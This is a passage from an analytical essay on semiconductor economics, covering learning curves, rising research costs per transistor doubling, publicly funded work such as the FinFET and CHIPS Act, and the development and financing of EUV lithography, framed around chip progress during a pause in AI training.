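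Companies keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, a company with a larger share has more power over the price and charges a wider margin:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is the assumed elasticity of demand, so a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.8%. A company with 45% of the market would have a cost 25% below the price, and one with 9% would have a cost 5% below it. Prices fall partly because margins shrink as rivals enter, and the formula keeps that part of the fall from being mistaken for learning. "Cost" here is net of the future savings a company expects from the experience of making one more chip.

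Costs fell by an average of 20% each time accumulated experience doubled, with estimates for individual generations ranging from 10 to 27%. Writers on the industry often repeated an older figure of 28%, which came from a simple comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975.

The memory-chip study that Lafond and colleagues cite found that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so companies owed more of their experience to others' production than to their own. The study also found that learning passed between countries as easily as within one.

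As in the wartime data, "experience" may include some research, because Irwin and Klenow had no figures for research done after production began. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, not to volume itself. If so, a chipmaker that loses sales could preserve some of its learning by keeping its engineers on that work, but if it laid them off, it could lose more learning than the drop in volume implies. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for companies making several products at once, and found that learning was strongest early in a product's life.

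These estimates imply that the loop slows down if nothing else drives it. If one doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% and sellers pass on the whole saving, annual sales rise by about 49% with an elasticity of 1.8. The next doubling takes twice as many chips, so even at the higher rate of sales it takes about a third longer than the last one. To keep doublings at the same pace, the elasticity would have to be about 3.1, well above the range of 1.5 to 2.3 in the studies that Irwin and Klenow cite.

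So the loop also needed new uses for computers or better chips, and both came. Langlois reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 10 to 4,000 in the industry's first decade and passed 500,000 in the second, while the cost of processing each chip hardly changed. Experience with one generation of DRAM mostly did not carry over to the next, so most of that gain had to come from something other than repeated production.

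### Push and pull within a generation of memory

Kim and Lee (2009), in *Measuring the Role of Technology-Push and Demand-Pull in the Dynamic Development*, used yearly shipments and prices from 1974 to 1998 to estimate how the balance between the two forces changes over the life of a DRAM generation. They found that technology-push was much stronger when a generation was new and that its lead then shrank rapidly, as buyers came to care more about price than additional memory. The exception was the 256K chip, for which push had no clear early lead. Kim and Lee attribute this to unusually rapid growth in demand between 1982 and 1985.

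The result depends heavily on how they define the two forces. Let Q be the improvement in quality over the previous generation, d the difference in price, α the value buyers place on quality, and β their sensitivity to price. Then

push = Q − β·d/α

pull = Q − d/α

Subtracting one from the other gives (1 − β)·d/α. Kim and Lee estimate a single α and a single β for each generation, so within a generation the gap between push and pull can change only when the price difference changes. New chips start out expensive and get cheaper, which by itself would produce most of the pattern they found. Their estimates of α are also negative for five of the seven generations, which taken literally would mean buyers disliked denser memory.

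The study therefore provides little evidence about why companies do research, but its prices are still informative. The price of the 64K chip fell from $2,771 per megabit to less than $16 over its life. Memory makers sold each new generation first to the few customers who would pay high prices, as Fairchild had done with the gates for Apollo, and reached the mass market only after the price had come down.

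## The growing research effort behind smaller transistors

Most of the gain in density had to come from research, which has become far more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

### How to count researchers from company accounts

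In a working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe how they reached this figure. They collected the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 toolmakers from around the world, including companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. They divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although companies spent part of it on equipment and materials. They measured effort in people because the theory they were testing predicts that a constant number of people can sustain constant percentage growth.

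Many of these companies also do research unrelated to density. Bloom and colleagues therefore made a narrower count, weighting each company's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Industry-wide research effort rose 8-fold between 1971 and 2014 by the narrowest count and 26-fold by the broadest. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, mostly because it started small, with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

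They assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year, rather than measuring progress year by year. They note that any recent slowing of Moore's law would only strengthen their result.

### Research productivity and effort

Their analysis rests on a simple identity:

progress = research productivity × research effort

If progress holds at 35% a year while research effort grows by 6.8% a year, research productivity must be falling by 6.8% a year. At that rate productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort in that time to keep the same pace.

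To explain the fall, Bloom and colleagues use a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research gets harder as the technology advances. Let A be the density of chips, S the research effort and g the growth rate of A. Then

g = α·A^(−β) × S

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Since productivity falls by 6.8% a year while A grows by 35%, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of density therefore takes about 14% more research than the last. Over 43 years of doublings, that compounds to roughly the 18-fold rise. Some forecasters apply a similar equation to AI itself, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

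A β of 0.19 is low compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimates of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. So chips are unusually easy to keep improving, even though their research productivity has fallen faster than the economy's. Bloom and colleagues attribute this faster fall to the rapid growth of chip research, which used up the easier improvements sooner. They suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that companies found it worth paying for research with steadily lower returns.

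### What happens if research stops growing

Suppose research effort stays flat from now on. Density still rises, and as it does, research productivity falls. In the equation, this makes 1/g increase by β every year. Starting from 35%, growth after t years is

g = 0.35/(1 + 0.068t)

Growth falls to about 21% a year after ten years and about 15% after twenty. It never reaches zero, because the same researchers keep solving problems and each doubling takes only 14% more work than the last. The first doubling takes 2.1 years and the fifth takes 3.6.

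The same equation gives results for other paths of research effort:

| Research effort | Growth rate after 10 years | Density gain in 3 years | Density gain in 10 years | Density gain in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 6.8% a year | 35% | 2.9 times | 33 times | 1,100 times |
| Grows 3.4% a year | 27% | 2.7 times | 21 times | 260 times |
| Stays flat | 21% | 2.6 times | 14 times | 83 times |
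| Halves and stays there | 13% | 1.6 times | 4.5 times | 14 times |

The gains are too high to use as forecasts, because density no longer doubles every two years, but the differences between the rows contradict the suggestion in the overhang debate that hardware gains would fall almost to zero if spending on chips stopped growing. They also show that flat research would matter little in a three-year halt.

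In this model, transistor density depends only on the total research done so far, so ten years at half effort raise it as much as five years at full effort. Real companies would probably make less progress at half effort than the model predicts, because engineers who leave take their know-how with them.

The flat-effort result changes little with the counting method. Growth after ten years is between 20% and 24% across the industry-wide counts. Bloom and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number raises progress by only 68%. In that version, growth falls to 23% after ten years of flat effort, and halving research would immediately cut the growth rate by about 40% instead of 50%.

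### What chip research costs now

Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* put chip companies' research spending at $68.4 billion in 2020 and forecast $89.3 billion for 2025. The industry passed that level by 2023. According to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending*, Intel spent $16.0 billion that year, 16% of the world total, which implies a total of about $100 billion. TechSpot reported that the 20 largest companies alone spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Nvidia raised its research budget by 47% to $12.5 billion, and TSMC by 8.8% to $6.36 billion.

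These totals cover chip companies but not toolmakers such as ASML, so they understate the research behind each node. Some of the money goes to catching up with rivals. Research spending by China's listed chip companies reached a record 107 billion yuan in 2025, or about $15 billion, according to TrendForce's *Moore Threads, MetaX Reportedly Top NVIDIA in R&D Ratios* (2026). Much of that money probably went to reproducing what companies elsewhere already know how to do.

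The Korean news report *삼성전자, 작년 R&D·설비투자 90조…반도체 기업 1위* (권, 2026) compares research and capital spending at the largest chip companies in 2025. The dollar figures here use an exchange rate of about 1,420 won to the dollar.

| Company | Research plus capital spending, 2025 | Research as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (apparently including phones and appliances) | $63 billion | 11.3% |
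| TSMC | $49 billion | 6.5% |
| Intel | $28 billion | 26.1% |
| SK Hynix | $25 billion | 6.7% |
| Nvidia | $25 billion | 8.6% |

Intel's percentages imply a research budget of about $14 billion, well below its 2023 level. Nvidia, by contrast, reported spending $13.4 billion on research in the six months to July 2026, more than in all of 2024 (NVIDIA, 2026).

Foundries do not publish the cost of developing a single node, so it is harder to find. Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, estimates that the cost of the research needed to get a first product ready for manufacture has risen by close to 30% per node. On that trend, the "7A" node (7 angstroms, or 0.7 nanometers) would cost just under $10 billion to develop, and he expects more than $8 billion even if the increase slows. If a node takes two and a half to three years, 30% per node is about 9 to 10% a year. That is close to Bloom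 and colleagues' 6.8% plus wage growth of about 3% a year.

Factories cost more than the research. TSMC's 2024 plan budgeted more than $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. Chip designers also have to pay for new design work at each node. Industry estimates put the cost of designing a complex chip for the newest nodes at several hundred million dollars, depending on how much of an earlier design the engineers can reuse.

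Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors, and Hutcheson calls TSMC "the last stronghold of logic". TSMC can afford the next node because its revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion. Even a $10 billion process would cost about 8% of one year's sales, spread over several years of development, but a foundry a tenth of TSMC's size could not pay for it.

### Whether the count measures the right things

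In a comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an economist calls constant percentage growth an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip holds over 30 million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than 100,000-fold since 1971. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but each doubling still takes more research than the last. That matters for any forecast of regular doublings, because it assumes constant percentage growth.

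Researchers also work on goals other than density, such as power consumption and reliability. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts that counting progress on these goals would make research look more productive. But productivity would have stayed constant only if the share of chip research aimed at density had fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which he finds hard to believe. A smaller shift is more plausible, since the end of Dennard scaling would have encouraged it, and would account for part of the 18-fold rise in research effort.

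If the industry employs more researchers because it makes more kinds of chip, the effort behind each kind may have grown much less than the total. The blog Nintil questions the inclusion of Broadcom and Analog Devices, whose products have little to do with increasing transistor density, and points out that Intel dominates the spending. It also notes that AMD improved its processors much more per research dollar than Intel did, so part of the apparent decline in the industry's research productivity may be specific to Intel.

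Nintil then repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment companies, which make smaller transistors possible but don't design chips for sale. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, and the number of researchers it could pay for rose 8-fold. Nintil treats this as agreeing with the narrow estimate of Bloom and colleagues, but that estimate covers 43 years. An 8-fold rise in 20 years is more than 10% a year, faster than the original 6.8%. Some of the increase must come from work that moved to TSMC from companies that used to run their own fabs, but product variety can't explain the increase.

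In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use 45 years of data on American companies to challenge the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They find that patents per unit of research have risen, but companies now grow less for a given growth in patents. This suggests that researchers are as inventive as ever but that each invention adds less to growth. For chips, research budgets still have to grow if each doubling takes more money, even if engineers file more patents per dollar.

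### Does the spending cause the progress?

Companies might also spend more on research because they earn more. The US chip industry has spent over 15% of its sales on research for 20 years, according to its trade association (SIA, 2025). An industry that budgets this way will hire more researchers whenever sales grow, whether or not developing the next node requires them.

A strict believer in technology-push could accept the 18-fold rise in research effort and still deny that chip progress depended on it, and the Moore's law data cannot rule this out. Bloom and colleagues compare rising research effort with a rate of progress they assume to be constant, so they have no year of extra research and extra progress to show that one caused the other. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this method "naive" and say it gives only rough estimates. They note that setting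 the effect of research to zero turns the equation into a model of exogenous growth, in which progress does not depend on research effort. In many fields, they write, no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than that model.

Company accounts suggest that research spending rises with revenue, but more slowly. Nvidia's revenue rose by 106% in the year to July 2026 and its quarterly research spending by 64%. At TSMC in 2025, the figures were about 32% and 21%. In both cases, research spending rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in revenue. Samsung raised its research and capital spending from 72 trillion won in 2021 to 89 trillion in 2023, even though its operating profit fell from 51.6 trillion won to 6.6 trillion. It evidently believed it needed the investment to stay competitive, but it also had reason to expect the memory market to recover. It would not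 have had that reason after a permanent loss of customers.

More research spending doesn't guarantee results. Samsung rose from seventh to third place in research spending in 2024, but analysts doubted that this would give it an advantage in 2-nanometer chips. Industry spending rose roughly 46% between 2020 and 2023, and doublings haven't become faster so far, although it may be too soon to tell. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could develop a new node with a research staff the size of 1971's. Most likely, the next node requires a large and growing minimum of research, and high revenue pays for that minimum plus some duplicated work.

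### What a steady trend leaves out

Moore's law held while research spending doubled about every ten years, and buyers in some market had to pay for each doubling. Projecting the trend forward another decade assumes that buyers will pay for another doubling, whatever share AI companies turn out to cover. The trend's steady history is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that chips would keep improving during a halt in AI training.

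By the same numbers, density would still improve greatly over ten years if research effort stayed flat. A halt would therefore slow that improvement sharply only if it cut research well below its present level and kept it there.

Companies can probably cut less of their research without harm than they once could. About 20 years ago, Hutcheson warned that research spending was growing by 12% a year and chip sales by only 6%, and that research would take 40% of sales by 2020. Companies avoided this by merging and sharing research, which removed duplicated work. He now sees little room for more mergers. So few companies still develop the most advanced processes that a large loss of revenue would soon lead to cuts in research that nobody else is doing.

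## Publicly funded research on transistors

Governments could pay for some of the research that chip companies give up. They have funded new transistor designs before, including one that companies left unused for more than a decade. If publicly funded research can replace private research, chip progress depends less on AI spending than it appears to from company accounts.

### Why flat transistors leaked

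In a flat transistor, current runs through a strip of silicon called the channel, with the gate on top. When the channel is very short, the gate can't control the silicon further down, so current leaks through even when the transistor is off.

Chenming Hu, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the problem in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011) by comparing a transistor's channel to a garden hose on a soggy lawn. Many hands pressing down can close a long hose, but a very short one has room for only one finger, and the ground beneath it gives way.

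Chipmakers coped by keeping the supply voltage high, which makes it easier to tell "on" from "off" but uses more power. The first three columns below use Hu's figures, and the last is the square of the ratio of the two voltages.

| Transistor generation | Voltage on the old trend | Voltage used | Power compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 2.5 | 2.5 | the same |
| 130 nm | 1.3 | 1.3 | the same |
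| 90 nm | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| 45 nm | 0.45 | 0.9 | 4 times |

Leakage of this kind helped end Dennard scaling.

Hu's team made the channel a thin upright ridge, or fin, and draped the gate over its top and both sides. This let the gate control the current from both sides instead of only from above. They called the device a FinFET, for "fin field-effect transistor". The fins in Intel's first FinFET chips were 8 nanometers wide and 34 nanometers high, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, so no part of the fin was more than about 4 nanometers from the gate.

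### DARPA's grant to Berkeley

In the mid-1990s, the industry was making 250-nanometer transistors, and the general view was that transistors could not shrink below 100 nanometers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for designs of 25 nanometers or less. Hu's colleague Jeffrey Bokor heard about the program while windsurfing with its director. Hu wrote out the technical proposal by hand on a flight to Japan.

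Accounts of when the Advanced Microelectronics program began differ by up to two years. DARPA's *Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI)* dates the launch to 1995, while Hu remembers the request for proposals coming in 1996. O'Reagan and Fleming (2018), in *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, date the request to 1997. Hu says his team got its contract in 1997 and published a working device in 1999.

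The program was small. DARPA's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide* (1999), its budget request to Congress, lists $2.4 million for Advanced Microelectronics in fiscal 1998, with $8.0 million planned for 1999 and $10.8 million for 2000. Berkeley's grant was only part of this total of about $21 million over three years.

No company was asking for a 25-nanometer transistor at the time. In its 1998 roadmap, the industry did not expect even a 35-nanometer gate until 2014, and it listed no known solutions for its targets after 2002. This supports the technology-push view, because publicly funded researchers built a working device long before anyone wanted to sell it.

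Hu said his FinFET team wanted to keep Moore's law going, so they were working on a problem the industry already expected to face. Their work therefore resembles the mission-oriented research in Project Hindsight more than the undirected research in TRACES.

Private research also contributed. O'Reagan and Fleming report that Digh Hisamoto of Hitachi had described a similar transistor in 1990, building on work at Texas Instruments in the 1980s. Several members of the Berkeley team credited him with the basic idea, although Hu recalled developing it independently. Hisamoto then joined the team while on leave from Hitachi. Companies might eventually have developed the device without DARPA, and IBM and AT&T had bid for the same program. But Hu said that even the researchers who wrote the earlier papers did not pursue the idea, because it looked hard to build.

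### From a working device to a product

Within months of the 1999 paper, Intel invited Hu to speak. He told people who asked that the FinFET would take about ten years to reach production. Intel announced in May 2011 that it would adopt the design, and the Japanese museum dates the first commercial chips to 2012, 13 years after the paper and 15 after the contract.

Hu told IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association, that chipmakers waited because the existing transistor "was not broken yet". They could still shrink it by using new materials and accepting higher power consumption, which was cheaper and safer than learning to make billions of identical fins. Weak demand does not explain the wait, because sales of phones and computers grew enormously in those years.

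Even in 2011, some of Intel's competitors thought the company was making a potentially disastrous multibillion-dollar gamble. Even $2 billion would have been nearly a hundred times the three-year budget for DARPA's whole program. Intel could take the risk because it expected to sell many processors for computers and servers. AI companies bought hardly any chips at the time, so neither the invention of the FinFET nor its first production depended on them. AI accelerators benefited later, when foundries offered FinFETs to their customers.

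The FinFET also succeeded partly because it was conventional enough for factories to make by adapting their existing methods. All ten to twelve proposals that DARPA received were for smaller versions of the standard silicon transistor, although the program's director had wondered whether the field would need an entirely new kind of device.

The search for a successor to the silicon transistor has gone less well. In *Scaling Moore's Wall*, Khan (2017) studied the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, in which companies and public agencies jointly funded university research on such a device. More than a decade after the initiative began, no one had found one. Public research may therefore be much better at extending an existing trajectory than at starting a new one, though two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

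DARPA is still looking for more efficient logic devices through its Fast and Curious program, which aims for 100 to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of today's transistors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artificial intelligence (AI) pushes military to next-gen computer performance with energy efficiency* (2026). A device that succeeded now would reach the market around 2040 if it took as long as the FinFET did.

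### SEMATECH and the effect on private research

Public money adds less to progress if companies respond by cutting their own research. The best-studied case is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 large American chipmakers founded with government support in 1987, when they were losing sales to Japanese rivals. It worked mainly on production methods and equipment, much closer to the market than the Berkeley project. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a critical magazine article, put SEMATECH's budget at about $240 million a year. Members paid half, DARPA paid $100 million, and state and local governments covered the rest.

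Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about the Sematech consortium. The first was that membership committed companies to more research that also helped their rivals, which would justify the subsidy. The second was that it mainly let members avoid duplicating one another's work, in which case they had reason enough to pay for it themselves. They found that members cut their overall research spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the second hypothesis.

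Even counting SEMATECH's own budget, total research spending fell by about $60 million a year if the members' reported research spending excluded their payments to the consortium, and by about $180 million if it included them. The estimate is uncertain because members accounted for 80% of American chip sales and may have differed from smaller companies in other ways. Lower spending also doesn't mean less progress if the companies had been duplicating each other's research.

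The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Sparking Innovation* (2020) argues the opposite about federal research in general, claiming that public funding increases private research and that each federal dollar has raised American GDP by $16.50. The association was lobbying for more federal money, so the figure deserves some suspicion. But both findings could be right about different kinds of research. Companies were already working on better production methods, so a shared program could replace some of their spending. Few companies would have paid for research on a 25-nanometer transistor in 1997, so DARPA's grant replaced little private research.

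During a halt to AI training, a consortium like SEMATECH could help companies get more from smaller budgets. It would help less than SEMATECH did in the 1980s if companies now duplicate little of each other's research, as Hutcheson's account suggests.

### Shared research centers

Chipmakers need to know whether a transistor that a university can make in small numbers can be made by the billions in a factory. Shared research centers test new devices and processes on industrial equipment before any company commits to production. The leading one is imec in Leuven, Belgium, which the Flemish government set up in 1984. Competing chipmakers and their suppliers send engineers there and split the cost of research they will all need.

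Imec's NanoIC pilot line is for chips beyond the 2-nanometer node. When imec announced it in 2024, it planned €2.5 billion in funding, with €1.4 billion from public sources and €1.1 billion from companies, including ASML. Public money would keep part of such a line running through a slump, but the companies' share depends on their revenue. The total is about an eighth of the cost of one of TSMC's first three Arizona fabs, and the line will not make chips in commercial quantities.

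American agencies have also shared costs with companies. *The Electronics Resurgence Initiative* (Lewis, 2018) describes six university centers, with more than 500 graduate students, that DARPA and the chip industry jointly funded with about $200 million over five years. At about $40 million a year, this is a cheap way to continue research on many ideas and train people who understand them.

### What became of the CHIPS Act research money

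The CHIPS Act of 2022 was supposed to expand American public research far beyond this scale. It provided $11 billion for chip research and $39 billion for factories and equipment. Most of the research money was to go to a National Semiconductor Technology Center with three shared facilities. The American Institute of Physics reports that the facilities were meant to fill the gap between small university experiments and research on a company's manufacturing line. One of them, in Albany, New York, would have given members access to EUV lithography, a technology that public laboratories had helped develop.

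Much of this plan collapsed in 2025. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department had awarded the nonprofit Natcast $7.4 billion to run the center. In August 2025, the department declared the agreement void, arguing that Natcast's creation had broken federal law, and Natcast closed the next month. The department later ended a $285 million institute for computer models of chip production and a $100 million packaging award, bringing the total value of canceled awards to $7.8 billion.

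By mid-2026, nearly four years after the act passed, the department had spent $506.8 million of the $11 billion. About $347 million of that went to its own research, mostly on measurement, and $64 million to closing down Natcast's projects. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion for factories, about 26 times what it had spent from the $11 billion.

New awards with different aims have begun to replace the old ones. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Department of Commerce awarded $900 million to three companies, including $150 million to xLight for a new EUV light source, and made preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. On July 29, it announced letters of intent with seven more companies for $874 million of research on the "compute supply chain", including memory, packaging and faster computer designs (Department of Commerce, 2026).

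These awards fit the AI market more closely than the FinFET grant fitted any market of its time. The government has taken shares in all three companies with final awards, and NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) now also invites proposals for direct government investment. A funder that hopes for a financial return has less reason to support a device that companies may ignore for ten years. Some of these projects would also lose their expected customers if AI spending collapsed, so this kind of public research depends partly on AI demand.

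### Public research and the cost of production

Public research budgets are small compared with private ones. A chart in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Research in the U.S* (2022) shows private chip research at 0.19%, apparently of American GDP in 2018, which would be about $39 billion. Even if the government had spent the full $11 billion evenly over five years, it would have added only about 6% to that each year. Public funding on that scale could not replace the private research behind a new node if companies made deep cuts.

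The FinFET shows that a small public budget can matter a great deal when it pays for work that companies consider too early. A government could fund several such projects through a ten-year halt in AI training for less than the price of one fab. The designs would still be available when the halt ended, and some might be good enough to replace the current transistor.

New transistors from publicly funded research would not add to a hardware overhang until a company manufactured them. That company would have to spend billions on production during the halt, and it would do so only if it expected to sell enough chips for phones, computers and other products. In 2011, Intel could expect enough sales without AI customers. Fabs cost much more today, so a company would now need a larger market outside AI than Intel needed then.

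## How extreme ultraviolet lithography was developed and paid for

Unlike the FinFET, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography needed an entirely new machine, which took more than 30 years and billions of dollars to develop. Public laboratories did much of the early research, but chipmakers and ASML paid for most of the work that turned it into a product.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a wafer, at a smaller size. Light spreads out as it passes through fine patterns, so lines that are too close together blur into one another. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

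feature size = k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k depends on the mask, the lighting and the light-sensitive coating, and it cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure. With k at 0.32, the formula gives these sizes:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
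| Deep ultraviolet | 193 nm | 1.35 | 46 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

The two EUV results match the resolutions in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware). EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than deep ultraviolet light, but the first EUV machines print features only about 3.5 times smaller because they focus a much narrower cone of light.

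Chipmakers can print finer features with 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet light by splitting a layer's pattern across several masks and exposing the wafer several times, but this is slower and risks more defects. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometer chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with deep ultraviolet. So at that node, EUV made it cheaper and simpler to produce chips that were already possible.

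An EUV machine works as follows:

1. A generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each about 30 micrometers wide.
2. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun, which gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light travels through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses.
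4. The light bounces off the mask, which is itself a mirror with absorbing material laid over it in the shape of the pattern. Older masks let the light through.
5. More mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer.

Even the best EUV mirrors absorb about 30% of the light that hits them, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and it became the hardest part of the machine to build.

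### Who paid for the early research

| Stage | Main sources of money | Years from start to first product in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First images, from 1986 | NTT and Bell Labs, then the US Department of Energy | 33 |
| US national program, from 1994 | Department of Energy | 25 |
| EUV LLC, from 1997 | Intel and other chipmakers | 22 |
| ASML's prototype, from 2001 | ASML | 18 |
| Co-investment program, from 2012 | ASML, Intel, TSMC and Samsung | 7 |

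In 1981, American researchers began studying whether soft X-rays, now called EUV, could form images for microscopes and telescopes. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society SPIE, Kinoshita was working on chip lithography at the Japanese telephone company NTT when he read about new mirrors for these wavelengths. He used such mirrors to project the first EUV images, but when he reported them in 1986, most of his audience did not believe him.

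Researchers at Bell Labs proposed similar work to the US government that year. The reviewers were extremely negative and wrote that features of 0.1 micrometers (100 nanometers) "would never be needed" in silicon chips. A team from the laser fusion program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete lithography system in 1988 and also met hostility. But William Brinkman of Bell Labs then persuaded the Department of Energy to fund research at Livermore and at Sandia National Laboratories (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*, written for ASML).

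Intel started its own $200 million EUV research program in 1992. When budget cuts ended the Energy Department's funding in the mid-1990s, Intel first paid to keep the researchers together and then organized a consortium, EUV LLC. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) names Motorola and AMD as its other early members. The consortium promised three national laboratories $250 million over three years, which Intel called the largest private investment ever in an Energy Department research project. The money covered all the laboratories' EUV costs, and in return the consortium got the commercial rights to their inventions.

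In 1997, a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace deep ultraviolet, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons or ions. Intel's money therefore influenced which technology advanced, as Dosi's theory allows demand to do.

The US government influenced who would sell EUV machines by refusing to let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers, then the world leaders in lithography. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and buy 55% of its EUV components from American suppliers. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that shutting out the Japanese companies had prevented strong competition in EUV. ASML's monopoly is therefore partly a result of the exclusion of Japanese companies, as well as of the technology's difficulty.

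### Why production came 13 years late

When the laboratories and six chipmakers unveiled a working prototype at Livermore, they expected factories to use EUV by 2005 (Anderson, *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*). Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV program in 1997, had predicted volume production in 2006. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

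ASML delivered its first two prototypes in 2006, to imec in Belgium and a research center in Albany, New York. It shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. By then the price had reached $120 million, up from the $15 to $20 million that toolmakers had quoted in 2001.

ASML's EUV machine could print fine patterns years before it could print them fast enough. It needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour, and ASML missed its own targets for so long that customers criticized it at conferences. Speed mattered because it affected the cost of each exposure. By a rough calculation, a $120 million machine that runs nonstop for five years at 125 wafers an hour costs about $22 per exposure, before power, repairs and staff. With a fifth of the light, it would run at a fifth of the speed and cost about $110 per exposure, and a chipmaker would do better to expose the wafer several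 times with an older machine.

Engineers extended the older deep ultraviolet machines to the 45-nanometer node and beyond, which made EUV less urgent. By 2005, several researchers were predicting that EUV would fail, and DARPA ended a lithography program on which it had spent about $1 billion since 1991. Canon stopped developing EUV machines in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, leaving ASML as the only company still working on them.

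Intel continued to fund EUV from its profits on personal computer processors even when chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001. It also invested $20 million in Cymer, a San Diego company developing the light source, and bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV. Chipmakers' support therefore did not depend only on the current state of the market, but the research then relied heavily on Intel's profits, and Intel expected the market to recover.

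ASML bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up work on the light source. Customers began ordering production machines in batches in 2016, according to ASML, and by 2018 they were spending billions on factories for them. At the end of 2021, chipmakers had 127 of the latest machines in use.

### The 2012 co-investment program

In July 2012, when the light source was still far too weak, ASML offered to sell its largest customers up to 25% of the company and asked them to help pay for its research (ASML, 2012). Intel joined at once. TSMC joined on August 5 (ASML, 2012), and Engineeringnet (2012) reported Samsung's terms later that month. All three paid €39.91 per share.

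| Customer | Stake | Payment for shares | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2,513 million | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3,854 million | €1,381 million |

The total paid for shares was larger than the €1.38 billion for research, but ASML kept none of the share money. It passed all of it on to its other shareholders in a cash payment scheduled for December 3 (ASML, 2012), and reduced the number of shares they held. VerWey's figure of $4 billion from Intel combines the payments for shares and research, so it greatly overstates what Intel paid towards developing EUV.

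Only €277 million of Intel's €829 million in research money was for EUV, and it was meant for generations after the machines ASML was then building. Another €553 million was for machines that could handle wafers 450 millimeters across instead of the standard 300. The larger wafers would have let a factory make about twice as many chips for a modest extra cost, but they never reached production.

ASML said the program was meant to develop both technologies faster, which suggests that it would have continued with EUV without the program, but more slowly. VerWey attributes the program to ASML being short of cash, but that is hard to reconcile with the €3.85 billion ASML paid to its shareholders.

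ASML's chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, said that Moore's law required ever larger investments, particularly from equipment makers. He also promised that the results would be available to every chipmaker without restriction. Together, these statements suggest why customers had to contribute. Much of the benefit of a better lithography machine goes to the companies that make chips with it, so ASML had less reason than its customers to want the work done quickly. But each chipmaker would have preferred to let a rival pay for research that all of them could use.

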